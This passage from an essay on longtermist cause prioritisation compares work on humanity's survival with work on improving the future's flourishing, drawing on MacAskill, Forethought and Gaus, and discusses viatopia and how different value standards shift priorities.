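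The first reply answers the world-government case well, because that case shows only that maxipok can fail, not that it often does. The second is harder to assess because it depends on how common moderate permanent losses are, which nobody can reliably estimate. Another reader defended maxipok on practical grounds, arguing that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

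Someone can accept the clusters and still think survival isn't enough. In an earlier post, *Beyond Maxipok*, Cotton-Barratt roughly accepted them but argued that reaching one of the best futures would require people to get a great many decisions right. They are very unlikely to do this by luck, so the great futures are probably those where some process reliably produces good decisions. Merely fine futures are worth little by comparison. He therefore recommended trying to bring about "good reflective governance" as well as preventing catastrophe, though he thought nobody yet understood it well enough to commit to a particular version.

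### Survival and flourishing

MacAskill compares the two kinds of work by treating the value of the future as the product of survival and flourishing. Survival, *S*, is the probability that people avoid a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing, *F*, is the average value of the future if they do, as a share of the value of a best feasible future. For illustration, he sets survival at 80% and flourishing at 10%.

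| What people achieve | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | None |
| Certain survival | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Perfect flourishing | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.72 |

Eliminating all risk to survival would do as much good as raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5%. Raising flourishing to 100% would do 36 times as much good.

For other estimates, the ratio is *S*(1 − *F*) / (*F*(1 − *S*)). Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) gives a range from 1.9 (65% survival, 50% flourishing) to 9,801 (99% survival, 1% flourishing). The ratio is 1 whenever *S* and *F* are equal. So someone with a bounded view, who puts the chance of survival at 80% and thinks survivors will achieve 80% of the possible value on average, has as much to gain from improving flourishing as from improving the chance of survival.

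The comparison also depends on what counts as surviving. In the supplement, people fail to survive if something practically guarantees that the future's value will be within 0.1 percentage points of zero. On a linear view, common-sense utopia scores at most 1 in 10²², so a society that permanently committed to it this century wouldn't count as surviving, even though everyone in it would be alive and happy. Trying to prevent that commitment would therefore count as working on survival.

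MacAskill's figures may exaggerate the value of preventing catastrophes, because worlds that need saving are probably worse than average. Forethought imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and would achieve 19% of the possible value if it survived. The badly run world has a 38% risk and would achieve 1%. These average to the same 80% chance of survival and 10% of the possible value as before. But if people learn that they have prevented a catastrophe, they are 95% likely to be in the badly run world, and the future they have saved is worth on average only 1.9% of the possible value. With these numbers, perfecting flourishing would gain about 185 times as much as perfecting survival.

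All of this assumes that the future is, on average, better than extinction. *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* shows how priorities depend on the range of likely futures. If terrible futures are reasonably likely, preventing them or making them less bad may matter most. If they are very unlikely but good futures vary enormously in value, turning moderately good futures into astronomically good ones may matter more than preventing extinction. If extinction is a serious risk and the alternatives are all moderately good, preventing it comes first.

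### Why the bigger problem may not come first

The 36-fold difference compares the gains from solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. On MacAskill's figures, cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to expected value. The same effort spent on flourishing would do as much good if it raised flourishing by an eighth of a percentage point, since 0.8 × 0.00125 = 0.001. Even that small increase may be hard to achieve, because people have very little idea how to raise the average value of the far future, while they have a fairly clear idea how to lower some risks.

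Neglectedness is a reason to prioritise flourishing over preventing catastrophes. Most people don't want to die, so they are likely to spend more on preventing catastrophes as the dangers become obvious. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country would be worth more than $1 trillion to Americans. But hardly anyone would pay to ensure that people put distant galaxies to their best use.

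Survival is the more tractable goal. A single company or country can stockpile protective equipment, build bunkers or pay for research on making AI safe. Laws about digital minds or the ownership of other star systems may need international agreement, and some people will oppose them out of self-interest. Work on these questions could also come too early or too late to matter. But Forethought notes that research on AI takeover seemed just as hopeless a decade earlier, when there were hardly any organisations to work for or donate to.

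Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these factors roughly cancel out. Taken literally, this would leave flourishing with its full advantage in scale, which Forethought puts at about a hundredfold. MacAskill claims only that flourishing and survival are roughly comparable, because he considers tractability the strongest objection to his view. His caution seems sensible, since the advantage would disappear if flourishing were a hundred times less tractable than Forethought guesses.

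People don't always have to choose between preventing extinction and improving the futures in which civilisation survives. In *Discussion Thread*, a forum debate about the same question, one participant noted that much existing work affects both. They thought preventing an AI takeover is almost entirely a way to improve futures in which some kind of civilisation survives, even if all humans die.

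### Aiming for the ideal or improving from here

Trying to reach the best future could also make things worse along the way. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus made a similar argument about justice in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). Neufeld and Watson, in *The Tyranny—or the Democracy—of the Ideal?*, describe the book as an attack on theorists who try to identify the ideal conception of justice, and a defence of an "Open Society" that does without a shared ideal. Gaus thinks societies are too complex, and their members too diverse, for anyone to be confident about what the ideal is or how to get there. Sometimes the nearest improvement lies in the opposite direction from the supposed ideal. Pursuing the ideal then means giving up a fairly certain gain for a much less certain one, and may make society less just in the meantime.

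The Niskanen Center's *How political idealism leads us astray* (2016) draws on Gaus to argue that people should give up fantasies of a radically different order and protect what they already have.

Suppose a society is worth 10. Familiar reforms would certainly raise that to 20. A radical path would lower it to 5, with some chance of eventually reaching 100. The radical path has the higher expected value if that chance is above about 16%, since 5 + 0.16 × 95 ≈ 20. So the fractional standard doesn't always favour the radical path, and the less sure people are about the ideal, the stronger the case for reform. But if the future is very long, a temporary fall from 10 to 5 matters little, and Gaus's worry would mainly be about getting stuck at 5, or about fairness to the people who live through the decline.

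In the 2026 forum discussion with Moorhouse, a reader raised a similar worry about *No Easy Eutopia*, where MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to a small, distant island. The reader preferred to think of society as a ship already at sea. Since MacAskill and Moorhouse think the ship will probably miss the island, the reader suggested improving the ship and continuing towards better waters.

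Moorhouse replied that aiming for great futures is also a rule of thumb, meant to lead people to roughly the plan with the highest expected value. It would be a bad rule if it meant, for example, giving someone total power and hoping they used it well. He hoped that aiming for great futures and gradually improving ordinary ones would usually lead to the same choices, and pointed out that concentrated power looks bad for both. The reader then recommended Gaus, whose argument is about cases where the two aims conflict.

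Both sides rely on metaphors. Wiens (2017), responding to Gaus, warned that people can overlook important parts of a subject if they let a metaphor define it. Unlike an island, which stays in place during the voyage, people's ideas about what makes a good society change as their society does.

### Viatopia

MacAskill's proposal is somewhere between aiming for an ideal and solving problems one at a time. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) uses the word "viatopia" for a stage that society could pass through on its way to a near-best future. Society could aim for this stage without yet knowing what a near-best future would be like, just as a teenager who doesn't know what career they want can still see that a good education will help.

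MacAskill rejects utopian plans because earlier generations were often sure they knew what a perfect society looked like, and many of their designs now seem dystopian. He also thinks it isn't enough to fix the most urgent problem first and then move on to the next, an approach the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. If AI soon creates many huge problems at once, people will need a way to decide which to tackle first. They might have to choose, for example, between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to make the world safer.

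He suggests that viatopia would have things that are useful whatever people are aiming for, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many futures possible and help better arguments win over time. This list is easier to agree on than a description of the best future, but it doesn't fully escape Gaus's objection, because someone still has to know which kinds of society lead to near-best futures to be sure that a society is on track. Keeping many futures possible also keeps bad ones possible, unless people rule some of them out. In a forum reply, Charbel Raphael recommended combining viatopia with local experiments and a budget for urgent problems, and thought the hardest part would be getting people to share the goal, since shared values usually come from history rather than design.

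The fractional standard gives us strong reason to take time to work out what to aim for. The affectable universe is shrinking so slowly that a thousand-year delay would lose only about one five-millionth of it. The risk of a catastrophe during the delay matters far more. If that risk were 0.01% a year, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for a thousand years would be about 90%, and flourishing would have to rise from 10% to about 11% to make up for the risk. This is why very low risk is such an important part of viatopia.

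### The same choices under the other standards

Someone who uses the absolute standard and wants as much value as possible will make the same choices as someone with the same values who uses the fractional standard. Other versions of the absolute standard and different thresholds can change priorities a great deal, because they change what counts as flourishing. The table keeps MacAskill's 80% chance of survival and uses made-up figures for flourishing, including his 10%.

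| What someone wants | What flourishing measures | Flourishing | Gain from perfecting flourishing, relative to survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest average share of the best, or the most value | Average value if people survive | 10% | 36 times |
| Humanity living wonderfully, in any numbers | Chance that survivors live wonderfully | 50% | 4 times |
| A future at least as good as today's world | Chance that survivors reach that level | 90% | 0.44 times |
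| A mostly-great future | Chance that survivors reach half the value of the best | 5% | 76 times |

A person with a low threshold for counting the future as a success should mostly try to prevent extinction, while a person with a very high threshold should care even more about flourishing than MacAskill does.

Thresholds also affect the choice about the world government. If success means avoiding existential catastrophe, the government raises the chance of success from 99% to 100%. If success means a mostly-great future, the choice depends on how close civilisation already is to the threshold. A civilisation with 60% of the value of the best future would drop to 57% and still pass, so the government is worth having. One with 51% would drop to about 48% and fail, so its chance of success would fall from 99% to zero.

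Someone who applies the absolute standard only to people alive today would probably reject the authoritarian government. Suppose these people have 40 years left on average and the 1% risk is spread evenly over the century. Removing the risk would give them an average of about one more month of life each. If the government also made their lives 5% worse, they would each lose the equivalent of two years. Someone who follows Frick in valuing humanity's survival for its own sake might accept the government, as long as they thought humanity could survive intact under it.

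The standards differ most sharply about waiting. A thousand years of reflection would reduce the value of the best possible future by only a tiny fraction, but everyone alive today could die before it ended. If only their welfare matters, and AI could extend their lives to 1,400 years, as Bostrom assumes, a long delay would deprive them of nearly everything they could have gained. Someone who wants the future to pass a threshold should wait only if waiting makes that more likely. If the threshold is a future at least as good as today's world, and they think a surviving humanity already has a 90% chance of reaching it, waiting can add at most ten percentage points to that chance, and even a small yearly risk of extinction could cancel the gain.
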